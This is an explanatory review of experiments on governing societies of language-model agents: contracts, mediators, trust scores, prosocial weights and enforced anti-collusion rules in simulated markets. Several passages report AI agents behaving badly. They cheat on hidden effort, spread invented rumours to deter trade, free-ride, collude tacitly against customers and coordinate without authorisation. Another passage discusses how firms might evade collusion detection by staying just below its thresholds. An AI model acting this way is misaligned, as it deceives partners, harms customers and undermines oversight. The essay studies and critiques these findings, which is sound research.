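Governance in this experiment cost nothing and never failed. The software recorded every action and made every payment correctly. Contracts scored 0.21 higher than repetition on the scale from 0 to 1. If the same difference held for A's task, where cooperation adds 12 units, it would be worth about 2.6 units, and a contract that cost more than that to enforce would be worse than repetition. The contracts were also complete, whereas a contract for B's report could not be.

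The experiment also left little room for trust. The prompt told every model to care only about its own points, so a model that understood its partners' instructions would have been wrong to trust them. To compare trust with governance, researchers would need at least one group of agents with some reason to cooperate even when it doesn't earn them more points.

Repetition is not a substitute for that population, because it relies on informal enforcement. When models explained their choices, they mostly cited their own payoffs and what a rational opponent would do. The experiment therefore compares assurance with and without written terms. Its results suggest that selfish models of differing ability cooperate more readily when the terms are written down, and that this difference nearly disappears once the models that play badly are gone.

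### A market in which contracts failed

Contracts did much worse in a more complicated setting. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent could make only one of three goods. It lost 1 unit of utility for each item it made and gained 3 for each item it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to trade. An agent that accepted an offer could deliver the goods it owed or take the other agent's goods and give nothing back.

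Each agent could trade and exchange messages with seven to nine neighbours. It remembered how they had treated it and could broadcast warnings to everyone. The market ran for 200 rounds, and from round 51 Ng and Shen added simple programs that always cheated, until these made up almost half of the market. They tried eight sets of rules, running each once.

| Rules added to talk and memory | Utility per honest agent over 200 rounds |
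|---|---|
| A mediator carries out trades for agents that delegate | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Two agents can sign a contract with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Everyone sees a trust score for every agent | 1,105 |
| Victims can pay a fee to file a complaint | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

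The market with no added rules did much better than the games with no mechanism in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues. This is unsurprising, because agents that trade repeatedly, remember cheaters and warn each other can already enforce honest dealing informally. Four of the seven rules added to the market left honest agents worse off than they were without them. The cheating programs can't explain this, because honest agents already earned less under each of those four rules than under none in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs had arrived.

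Contracts failed partly because agents needed a new one for each trade. One agent had to propose terms, the other had to review and sign them, and then both had to deliver. Agents created 4,817 contracts, of which 723 were rejected and 725 expired unanswered. Of the 3,330 that came due, 708 were broken by one party. Agents made only 2,717 trades in all, compared with 12,563 in the market with no added rules. Ng and Shen say that self-interested agents saw the penalty clause as a risk to themselves, and that honest agents gained nothing from a threat they did not need.

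The penalty for breach was also a flat 6 units, paid to the victim. This is twice the value of one item, but it may be too low for a large trade. If a trader owes five items, keeping them could be worth 15 units if another agent will swap five useful goods for them. A penalty proportional to the size of the trade might have worked better.

The mediator avoided most of this trouble. If both sides delegated a trade to it, it exchanged the goods, so neither could cheat. There was also no form to negotiate or fine to collect. Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing betrayal works better than punishing it. But their mediator could prevent betrayal only because the market's software held the goods and could count them.

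Ng and Shen then tried to undermine the mediator with hostile agents that ran on the same model. They wrote six versions of the hostile prompt, and the most effective one reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%, to 1,350. Agents given this prompt mentioned a real trade and added an invented motive, for instance that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. An honest agent could look up the trade but could not disprove the motive. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The mediator could not prevent this loss because it protected only agents that went ahead with a trade, and the rumours had put others off trading.

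The first hostile prompt increased honest agents' utility by 14%. Ng and Shen think this happened because the hostile agents added to the supply of trades. If so, the result is a useful warning about prompts, but it may also reflect variation between runs. The gap between contracts and no added rules was only about 7%, so another run could reverse it. The 43% fall under paid punishment is harder to attribute to chance.

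### When agents can pay to punish

Ng and Shen attribute the failure of paid punishment to free-riding. An agent could spend 1 unit to take 3 from a cheat, but everyone would benefit while only the punisher paid. This can explain why agents might not punish, but not why they did so much worse than with no added rules. If nobody had punished, the result should have been close to 1,209 instead of 685. Either the agents punished often enough to do damage, or the option distracted them from trading. The complaints system raises the same puzzle, because it should do no harm if nobody uses it. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people who could fine each other but not talk also wasted much of what they had gained, though the agents in this market could talk.

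*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested paid punishment more widely, using public goods games. Ng and Shen report that conventional language models contributed 69% to 94% of what they could, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which reason at length before they answer, contributed 27% to 63% and argued explicitly for free-riding. Punishment did not stop the reasoning models from free-riding, although it may have been more effective with the conventional models.

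It is less clear that reasoning was the cause, because the o-series models differ from conventional ones in many aspects of their training. Tewolde and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and found that both versions defected almost every time when there was no mechanism. The small Qwen model, which is not a reasoning model either, did the same. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even conventional models on text that reasoning models produced. On this evidence, an operator can't expect cooperation just because its agents do not reason at length.

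### Choosing partners

The second-best rule in the market let agents drop a partner and ask for a new one, and also showed them everyone's trust score. Publishing the scores without partner choice gave a much lower figure, 1,105, so the freedom to leave seems to explain the higher result, though the evidence comes from single runs.

Ng and Shen took the idea from RepuNet, a system in which agents form opinions of each other, share them, and cut links to agents they think badly of. They report that it raised the rate of cooperation in public goods games from 0.19 to 0.85.

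In contrast to these results, reputation did poorly in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, where each agent had to play whichever partner it drew. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who meets a known cheat can protect itself only by defecting, and the next partner sees that defection on its record. In a three-player public goods game, a player can't withhold its contribution from the cheat without also hurting the third player. In the trust game, A can avoid dealing with a known cheat by keeping the money, and reputation scored highest there, at 0.67 for the simpler form. Reputation may therefore work better when agents can refuse to deal, but this explanation comes after the fact, and four games are a weak test of it.

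The design of the score matters too. In the market, each agent started with a perfect trust score of 1. After every trade, the new score was nine-tenths of the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent had delivered. An agent that cheated in its first five trades would still have a score of 0.59. The cheating programs that joined in round 51 therefore started with the best possible reputation and lost it slowly. A lower starting score would have protected the others sooner, but it would also have put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

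### Contracts that cover a whole project

Making one agreement at the start of a project avoids the delay of signing a contract for every trade. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested this with a board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). Two players cross a grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the square's colour for each move. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two neutral chips. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over, but gets nothing otherwise.

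In one version, a player can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves, but can break that promise. Contracts make such promises binding. The two agents negotiate for up to eight turns before the game starts. In one type of contract, a separate language model turns their agreement into a list of squares and payments that the software enforces, and a player who can't pay as promised scores zero. In a second type, the agreement stays in the form of a conversation, and the separate model checks at every move whether it applies. In the third type, players can promise each other a share of their points for finishing.

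Wyse and colleagues had each of six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3, play against a copy of itself on 80 boards. They found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

The models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help, even though the other could help without losing any points. The stronger player can reach the corner alone in six moves, finishing with ten chips and 70 points. If it swaps one red chip for one blue, it still finishes with ten chips and 70 points, and the weaker player may get 70 points instead of none. A purely selfish player would be indifferent to this swap, so slight goodwill or a small reward would be enough to make it agree. For example, the weaker player could promise 10 points on finishing, which would leave the stronger player with 80 and the weaker with 60.

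An agent's willingness to help when it loses nothing by helping is a good test of its disposition, because no fine or threat is needed to make the help worthwhile. But a refusal isn't clear evidence of a bad disposition, since the agent may not have noticed that it would lose nothing by swapping, or may have been holding out for a better deal.

Copies of the same model are also unusually similar partners. Two companies' agents may write in different styles and read an ambiguous clause differently, so contracts that work between copies might fail between them. The version with ordinary-language contracts depends most on interpretation, since someone has to decide what the players meant. Wyse and colleagues found their judge highly accurate, but the agreements it read were about coloured squares, and disputes over whether a report is good enough would be harder to settle.

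### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

The mechanisms so far mostly change what an agent gains by cheating. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents learn about a partner whose behavior the game's incentives won't change. Five agents negotiated over five issues in a project, such as its budget and location. Each had private preferences and a minimum it would accept. A deal needed the support of four agents, including its proposer. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail.

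The same five agents played 20 such games, each with up to 15 rounds of proposals. After every game, each agent privately gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, and carried only those scores into the next game. Because the scores were private and the saboteur's goal never changed, they affected play mainly by informing each agent's own choices. This makes the experiment a closer test of trust than the repeated games, although a score based on past votes may reflect reliability more than character.

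In the main setting, where two of the four honest agents had instructions to bargain hard, the agents ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth game. But identifying the saboteur did not reliably help them reach agreement. They did better when the prompt also explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal in the second setting, where only one honest agent bargained hard and agents chose their own criteria for trust.

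| What the agents had | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Their own scores, no advice | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Advice and their own scores | 68.5% | 52.5% |

Both models did clearly better with accurate scores than in the rows with fixed or random scores, so advice alone was not enough. Sarker and colleagues also gave Grok agents the advice along with scores that agents had formed without the advice. Deals rose from 45.0% to 61.5%, so most of the gain came from agents using the same knowledge better.

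The benefit varied by model. In the main setting, the same trust scores and advice raised Grok's rate from 41.5% to 53.5% but left Gemini's at 47%. Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because some of the others accepted deals below their own minimum, while reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini already reached a deal in more than 94% of games, leaving very little for trust scores to add.

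The voting rule explains why trust mattered so much to the others. If the saboteur always votes no, an honest agent's proposal passes only if the other three honest agents all accept it. If each accepts half the time, one proposal in eight passes. If each accepts two-thirds of the time, three in ten pass. A modest increase in willingness to accept a trusted partner's offer can therefore more than double the number of proposals that pass.

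In about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores in the main setting, an honest agent had proposed a deal that every honest agent could accept, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. If the group could have suspended a member whom most of them distrusted, and the remaining four could still pass a deal with one vote against, a single hard bargainer could not have blocked it.

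## Whether good dispositions can replace rules

Researchers who test contracts, mediators and reputation systems usually tell the agents to pursue their own interests, then change the rules around them. Developers could instead change what the agents care about. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is necessary. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out which rules lead self-interested people to a good result. The paper claims to prove that rules leave some loss that only a change in the agents can remove, so agents "must be built to be intrinsically prosocial".

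### An agent that counts the group's total

A prosocial agent gives weight to the welfare of others in its group as well as its own. Huang and colleagues define one that chooses whatever maximises

own payoff + *w* × the group's total payoff.

A selfish agent has a *w* of zero. The total includes the agent's own payoff, so even an agent with a very large *w* gives that payoff some weight.

In A's task, B gets 10 by honouring the trust, and the two together get 20. By betraying A, B gets 16, and that is also the total. B therefore honours the trust when

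10 + 20*w* ≥ 16 + 16*w*, that is, *w* ≥ 1.5.

At a weight of 1.5, B values a unit for A 0.6 times as much as a unit for itself, so B does not have to care about A as much as about itself.

The weight B needs to put on the total is its gain from betrayal divided by the fall in the total, here 6 / 4. If skimped work still left A with 3 units, the total would fall by only 1, and B would need a weight of 6. If skimped work left A with 5, the total would rise from 20 to 21, and B would betray A at any weight. A conscientious B would do the job properly in all three cases because it had agreed to. An agent that cares about the total may be generous, but A can't count on it to keep a promise when doing so lowers the group's total.

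### Cases that a rule cannot tell apart

Suppose the sources for A's report are doubtful in half of all jobs and sound in the rest, and only B can see which. If they are doubtful and B doesn't check the facts, A loses 7 units. If they are sound, checking only delays the report, and A loses 2 units. An inspector can see whether B checked, but not whether the sources were doubtful.

| Rule | Total with sound sources | Total with doubtful sources | Average |
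|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Never check | 20 | 13 | 16.5 |
| Check only when needed (no inspector can enforce this) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Huang and colleagues describe this kind of problem by sorting the possible states of the world into cells. A rule can depend on the cell but not on the state within it. They call a cell "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all its states. A cell that includes both sound and doubtful sources is incontractible.

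An incontractible cell does not guarantee a loss, though. A could drop both rules and pay B a flat fee. If checking costs B nothing, B has no reason to make the wrong choice, so checking only when needed is a Nash equilibrium even for a selfish B. To rule out such cases, Huang and colleagues assume that under every rule the designer could use, there is a positive chance of a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium among selfish agents. They call this assumption Property 5.

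Their main theorem says that, given Property 5, every such rule leaves an expected loss, even if selfish agents always reach the best equilibrium open to them. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any rule in the class. By Property 5, it leaves some states in which no best outcome is an equilibrium.
2. In those states, even the best equilibrium has a lower total than the best outcome.
3. In all other states, an equilibrium can at most match the best outcome.
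4. The states in step 1 have a positive chance of occurring, so the average loss is above zero.

This argument is valid, but Property 5 already contains nearly all of the conclusion. The full proof needs only Property 5 and the existence of some equilibrium, and it never uses the idea that a rule cannot tell some states apart. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that a clever enough rule could fix a particular market, because Property 5 assumes that no such rule exists.

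The paper's appendix has the more useful argument. It gives two conditions under which Property 5 holds in dilemmas where each agent does better by defecting, whatever the others do.

Fees and fines can fail to deter defection under two conditions. The first is that the evidence looks the same whether or not an agent defects. If B's report has the right number of pages either way, B gets the same fee and the same fine, and still gains 6 by skimping. The second is that the evidence is good but the designer can't change B's payment by enough. If B can lose at most 5 units, that loss can't offset a gain of 6 from skimping. Both are familiar reasons why contracts are incomplete.

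The appendix models a rule as a set of payments. A barrier can work where payments do not, because it doesn't need evidence. A locked drug cupboard stops a nurse from taking drugs even if nobody could prove a theft.

Huang and colleagues accept that Property 5 fails when a contract can cover everything, or when payments are unlimited and depend on the right outcome. Their abstract says that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, while the abstract for the conference version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* says that no "common" one can. Neither word appears in the theorem, which covers exactly those rules that satisfy Property 5. Applying the theorem to a particular market therefore requires checking whether the rules available there satisfy that property.

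### Whether the loss has a minimum

Huang and colleagues also state, as Corollary 7, that no rule in the class can push the loss below some fixed positive amount. This does not follow from the theorem alone. There are infinitely many possible rules, so their losses could be 1 unit, half a unit, a quarter, and so on, getting arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

The corollary therefore needs further assumptions, and the paper's set-up supplies most of them. There are finitely many states and actions, and every state has a positive probability, so there is a smallest state probability and a smallest possible shortfall from the best total. Their product is a lower bound on the average loss. If the least likely state has a 1% chance and the smallest shortfall is 4 units, every rule loses at least 0.04 units per job on average. A loss that small gives little reason to redesign the agents,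 but the true loss may be much larger because the formula uses the smallest probability and the smallest shortfall.

The proof also treats an equilibrium as one definite combination of actions. But some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have an equilibrium only if players choose at random. If the paper allows random choice, one rule might lead agents to the best outcome 90% of the time, another 99%, another 99.9% and so on, and the minimum might not exist. If it doesn't allow random choice, it has to assume that every rule in the class produces a game with an equilibrium that doesn't need it. The corollary holds under that assumption, which the paper doesn't defend.

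### What a larger weight can and cannot do

Huang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a large enough *w* makes a best outcome an equilibrium in every state. They also show that any best outcome that is already an equilibrium among selfish agents remains one when *w* is raised for everyone. Designers can therefore make all agents more prosocial without disrupting cooperation that already works.

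But the agents have to know which outcome is best. A prosocial B who can't tell sound sources from doubtful ones is in the same position as the inspector.

Caring about the total also does not guarantee coordination. Suppose the two hunters in the stag hunt care only about the total, and each expects the other to hunt hare. Both then hunt hare, for a total of 6. If one switched to the stag, that hunter would get nothing and the total would drop to 3, so neither switches. Like selfish hunters, they will hunt the stag only if each expects the other to do so.

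### Hidden effort in table games

To test their theory, Huang and colleagues had pairs of agents, both running on the same model, play 27,000 one-off games based on the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each game came with a business story and its payoffs. In one, two companies that rent out AI models decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud and how much effort to put into it. Outsiders can't see that effort. If both enforce safeguards with high effort, each gets 46 points.

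In some games the agents could first negotiate an agreement, which was either enforced or left as text. To enforce an agreement, another model turned the text into a program that could fine the agents, move points between them or replace their actions. Neither kind of agreement could refer to the agents' effort, and the program could not change their effort.

The five models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's total, and some had neither instruction. The table shows how often, on average, they reached the highest possible total in the games with hidden effort.

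| Game and agreement | Told to maximise own payoff | Told neither | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

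Under enforced agreements, selfish agents chose the cooperative action 82% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98% in the stag hunt, but they lost most of the benefit by skimping on hidden effort. When Huang and colleagues removed the hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced agreements shrank from at least 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that selfish agents cheat on what a contract can't enforce.

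The near-perfect results in the last column are weaker evidence for prosociality. The agents could see the payoffs and had instructions to maximize the total, so they mainly had to find the largest one. Under the theory, any weight above some threshold is enough, but the experiment compared a weight of zero with an effectively infinite one.

The middle column may matter more to people who deploy these models. When the models had no instruction about whose payoff to maximise, they rarely reached the best outcome without an agreement. With an agreement, they reached it more than 80% of the time, and enforcement did not help. An example prompt in the paper told agents to honour their commitment, so they may simply have been obeying it. But the agreement could not mention effort, and they usually chose high effort anyway. They behaved more like people who keep to the spirit of a deal than like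 agents with a large *w*.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most current models are not prosocial without special instructions. They estimated each model's *w* from simple games with no agreement and no hidden effort. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for three others. Only GPT-4o had a clearly positive weight, about 4.1, though the data gave no firm upper limit. On these figures, GPT-4o would honour A's trust and the other four would not. The table suggests this could change if A and B first made an agreement, so a single number probably does not capture a model's disposition.

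Telling a model that an agreement would be enforced also affected its behaviour. In a smaller test, Grok 4.1 Fast played under a fixed agreement to cooperate. It broke the agreement in 4% of choices when told in the prompt that someone would enforce it, and in 27% when told that nobody would.

### Five agents and a lake

In a longer experiment, five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they left at the end of a month doubled, up to that limit, but if the stock fell below 5 tons, the fishing ended. The best steady plan is for each agent to take 10 tons a month. This leaves 50 tons, which grow back to 100, and the group catches 600 tons in a year. In a harder version, the stock grew by an unpredictable factor instead of doubling.

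Huang and colleagues varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five and ran the simulation 900 times. Averaged over all conditions, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's catch by about 120 tons and made the lake last about four months longer. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced agreements lowered it by about 28 tons when growth was predictable and made no clear difference when growth was unpredictable.

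This loss differs from the one the theorem describes. When growth is predictable, a perfect contract is easy to write (10 tons each), but the agents often wrote contracts that were far too cautious. One group of GPT-4o agents limited everyone to 1.5 tons a month until the stock reached 75 tons. At 70 tons, the five of them could have taken 20 and still had a full lake the next month, but their contract allowed only 7.5. Groups with an inefficient contract renegotiated it in only 12% of the rounds in which it was holding them back.

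Groups with good intentions sometimes needed a better rule more than better motives. In one set of five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents, enforced contracts and unpredictable growth of the fish stock, every lake survived, but three of the groups caught very little.

### The cost of meeting a selfish partner

Huang and colleagues admit that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and that a single defector can make a group collapse. A's task shows how far this can go. Suppose that A is prosocial, B is selfish, and A knows it. If A keeps the task, A gets 4 and the total is 8. If A entrusts it, B will betray A, who gets nothing, but the total is 16. A entrusts the task when

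16*w* > 4 + 8*w*, that is, *w* > 0.5.

So an A with a weight of 1.5 will hand the task to a known cheat, even repeatedly. By the paper's measure this is an improvement because the total has doubled, but the publisher that A works for has lost 4 units and would probably switch to a more selfish agent.

The research firm faces a similar choice about B. Suppose clients can't tell selfish agents from prosocial ones, so they entrust tasks to both. A selfish B then earns the firm 16 units per job, and a prosocial B earns it 10. If clients can tell them apart and refuse to deal with selfish agents, a prosocial B still earns 10, but a selfish one earns only 4. The firm therefore gains from deploying a prosocial B only if clients can verify that it is prosocial. Tewolde makes the related point that prosocial prompts or training can help when model providers and users choose to deploy them.

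Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for the prosocial setting before working together. In their experiments, the setting was a line in the prompt, which is easy to show to a partner but can easily be contradicted by another line. Developers could instead train prosociality into the model's weights, which would make it harder to remove but also harder for a partner to see.

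Testing behaviour may be more practical. A platform could run tests like those the Cooperative AI Foundation proposes, admit only agents that pass, and hear appeals from those that fail. That would be formal governance, and A would rely on the platform to recognise a good disposition.

### Prosocial towards whom?

Huang and colleagues count only the players in the game toward the group's total. This causes no trouble in A's task, which affects nobody else, but it matters a great deal in a market, where the customers are not players.

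Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If one firm makes 4 units and the other makes *q*, the price is 8 − *q*. The second firm's profit, *q*(8 − *q*), is highest when *q* is also 4. So two selfish firms make 4 units each, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

If the firms care only about their joint profit, they choose the total output *Q* that maximizes *Q*(12 − *Q*), which is 6 units, or 3 each. The price rises to 6, and each firm earns 18.

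Economists measure customers' gain as consumers' surplus, the difference between the most customers would have paid and what they paid. In this market, it equals half the square of total output.

| What each firm cares about | Output per firm | Price | Joint profit | Consumers' surplus | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| The two firms' joint profit | 3 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
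| Its own profit plus 1.5 times everyone's total | 5 | 2 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

When the firms care about each other, they gain 4 units between them and their customers lose 14. When they also care about their customers, at the same weight of 1.5 that makes B honour A's trust, output rises and the price falls to 2. But each firm then earns 10 instead of 16, so neither has a commercial reason to deploy an agent that cares about customers. In A's task, by contrast, a trustworthy B earned more than one that nobody would hire.

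Customers benefit from the firms' distrust of each other. Suppose the firms agree to make 3 units each, and one of them secretly makes 4.5. The price falls to 4.5, the cheat earns 20.25 instead of 18, and its partner earns 13.5. The extra profit from cheating makes price-fixing hard to sustain among selfish firms. Agents that care about joint profit would not be tempted to cheat, because cheating lowers the joint profit from 36 to 33.75.

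Huang and colleagues say that adding up welfare can produce unfair outcomes. In their experiments, they made the outcome with the highest total welfare also fair and best for each player, so a conflict like the one in this market could not arise.

Outsiders can also suffer when agents cooperate in ways that nobody approved. The research organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorisation in the Hugging Face incident. Whether more cooperation among agents is desirable therefore depends partly on who is in the group.

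### A written ban and an enforced one

The *Institutional AI* study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules can stop firms run by language models from cooperating at their customers' expense. Two firms sold two products over many rounds, and each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit. They saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept their own notes, but they could not talk to each other.

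Firms in such a market can collude without communicating by each leaving one product to the other, so that both face less competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore measured how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. They compared both measures with the values expected from independent, selfish firms, and graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

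They ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no governance. In the second, the prompt contained a written "constitution" that banned collusion, dividing up the market and holding back output. It also warned the firms that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a detection program checked public data and opened a case when it found signs of collusion. Firms first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. Firms that improved could earn relief from their fines. Every firm saw its own status and its competitor's in each round.

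| Outcome | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade for collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The markets paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with one another. Enforced rules lowered the average collusion grade in all six pairings. The written ban had mixed effects, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

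The program imposed penalties in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. In the two-firm market, where the price is 12 minus total output, collusion raises each firm's profit by 2 units, to 18. A 35% fine on that profit is 6.3 units, so it would deter a selfish firm if the chance of being fined were at least about one in three.

It is less certain that customers benefited. The program fined firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and sent them notices to diversify. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then graded collusion by the same two features. The results show that firms changed the behaviour they were fined for, but not that prices fell. Lower profits don't prove that customers benefited, because some of the money went on fines. Some specialisation may even be useful when each firm is better at making a different product.

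The study also doesn't show that the fines alone made the difference. Firms under enforced rules received new information about their conduct every round, along with advice on how to recover, while firms under the written ban saw the same text each time. Another group that received the information and advice but no fines would have helped separate their effect from that of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms may learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors.

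They conclude, almost contrary to Huang and colleagues, that designers should shape the agents' incentives from outside rather than rely on the agents to adopt good values. The two sets of results are compatible because every quantity in the simulated market was public, while effort in the table games was hidden. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, a group that includes Huang, argue for rules in workshop slides: "Aligned individuals are not enough; group-level design is needed."

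Agents' regard for one another can also make some rules less effective. Suppose that a regulator pays 5 units to any firm that reports its partner for price-fixing, and fines the partner 20. A selfish firm would report its partner to gain 5, but a firm that cares about joint profit would keep quiet because the two firms together would lose 15. The regulator would then have to find the evidence itself.
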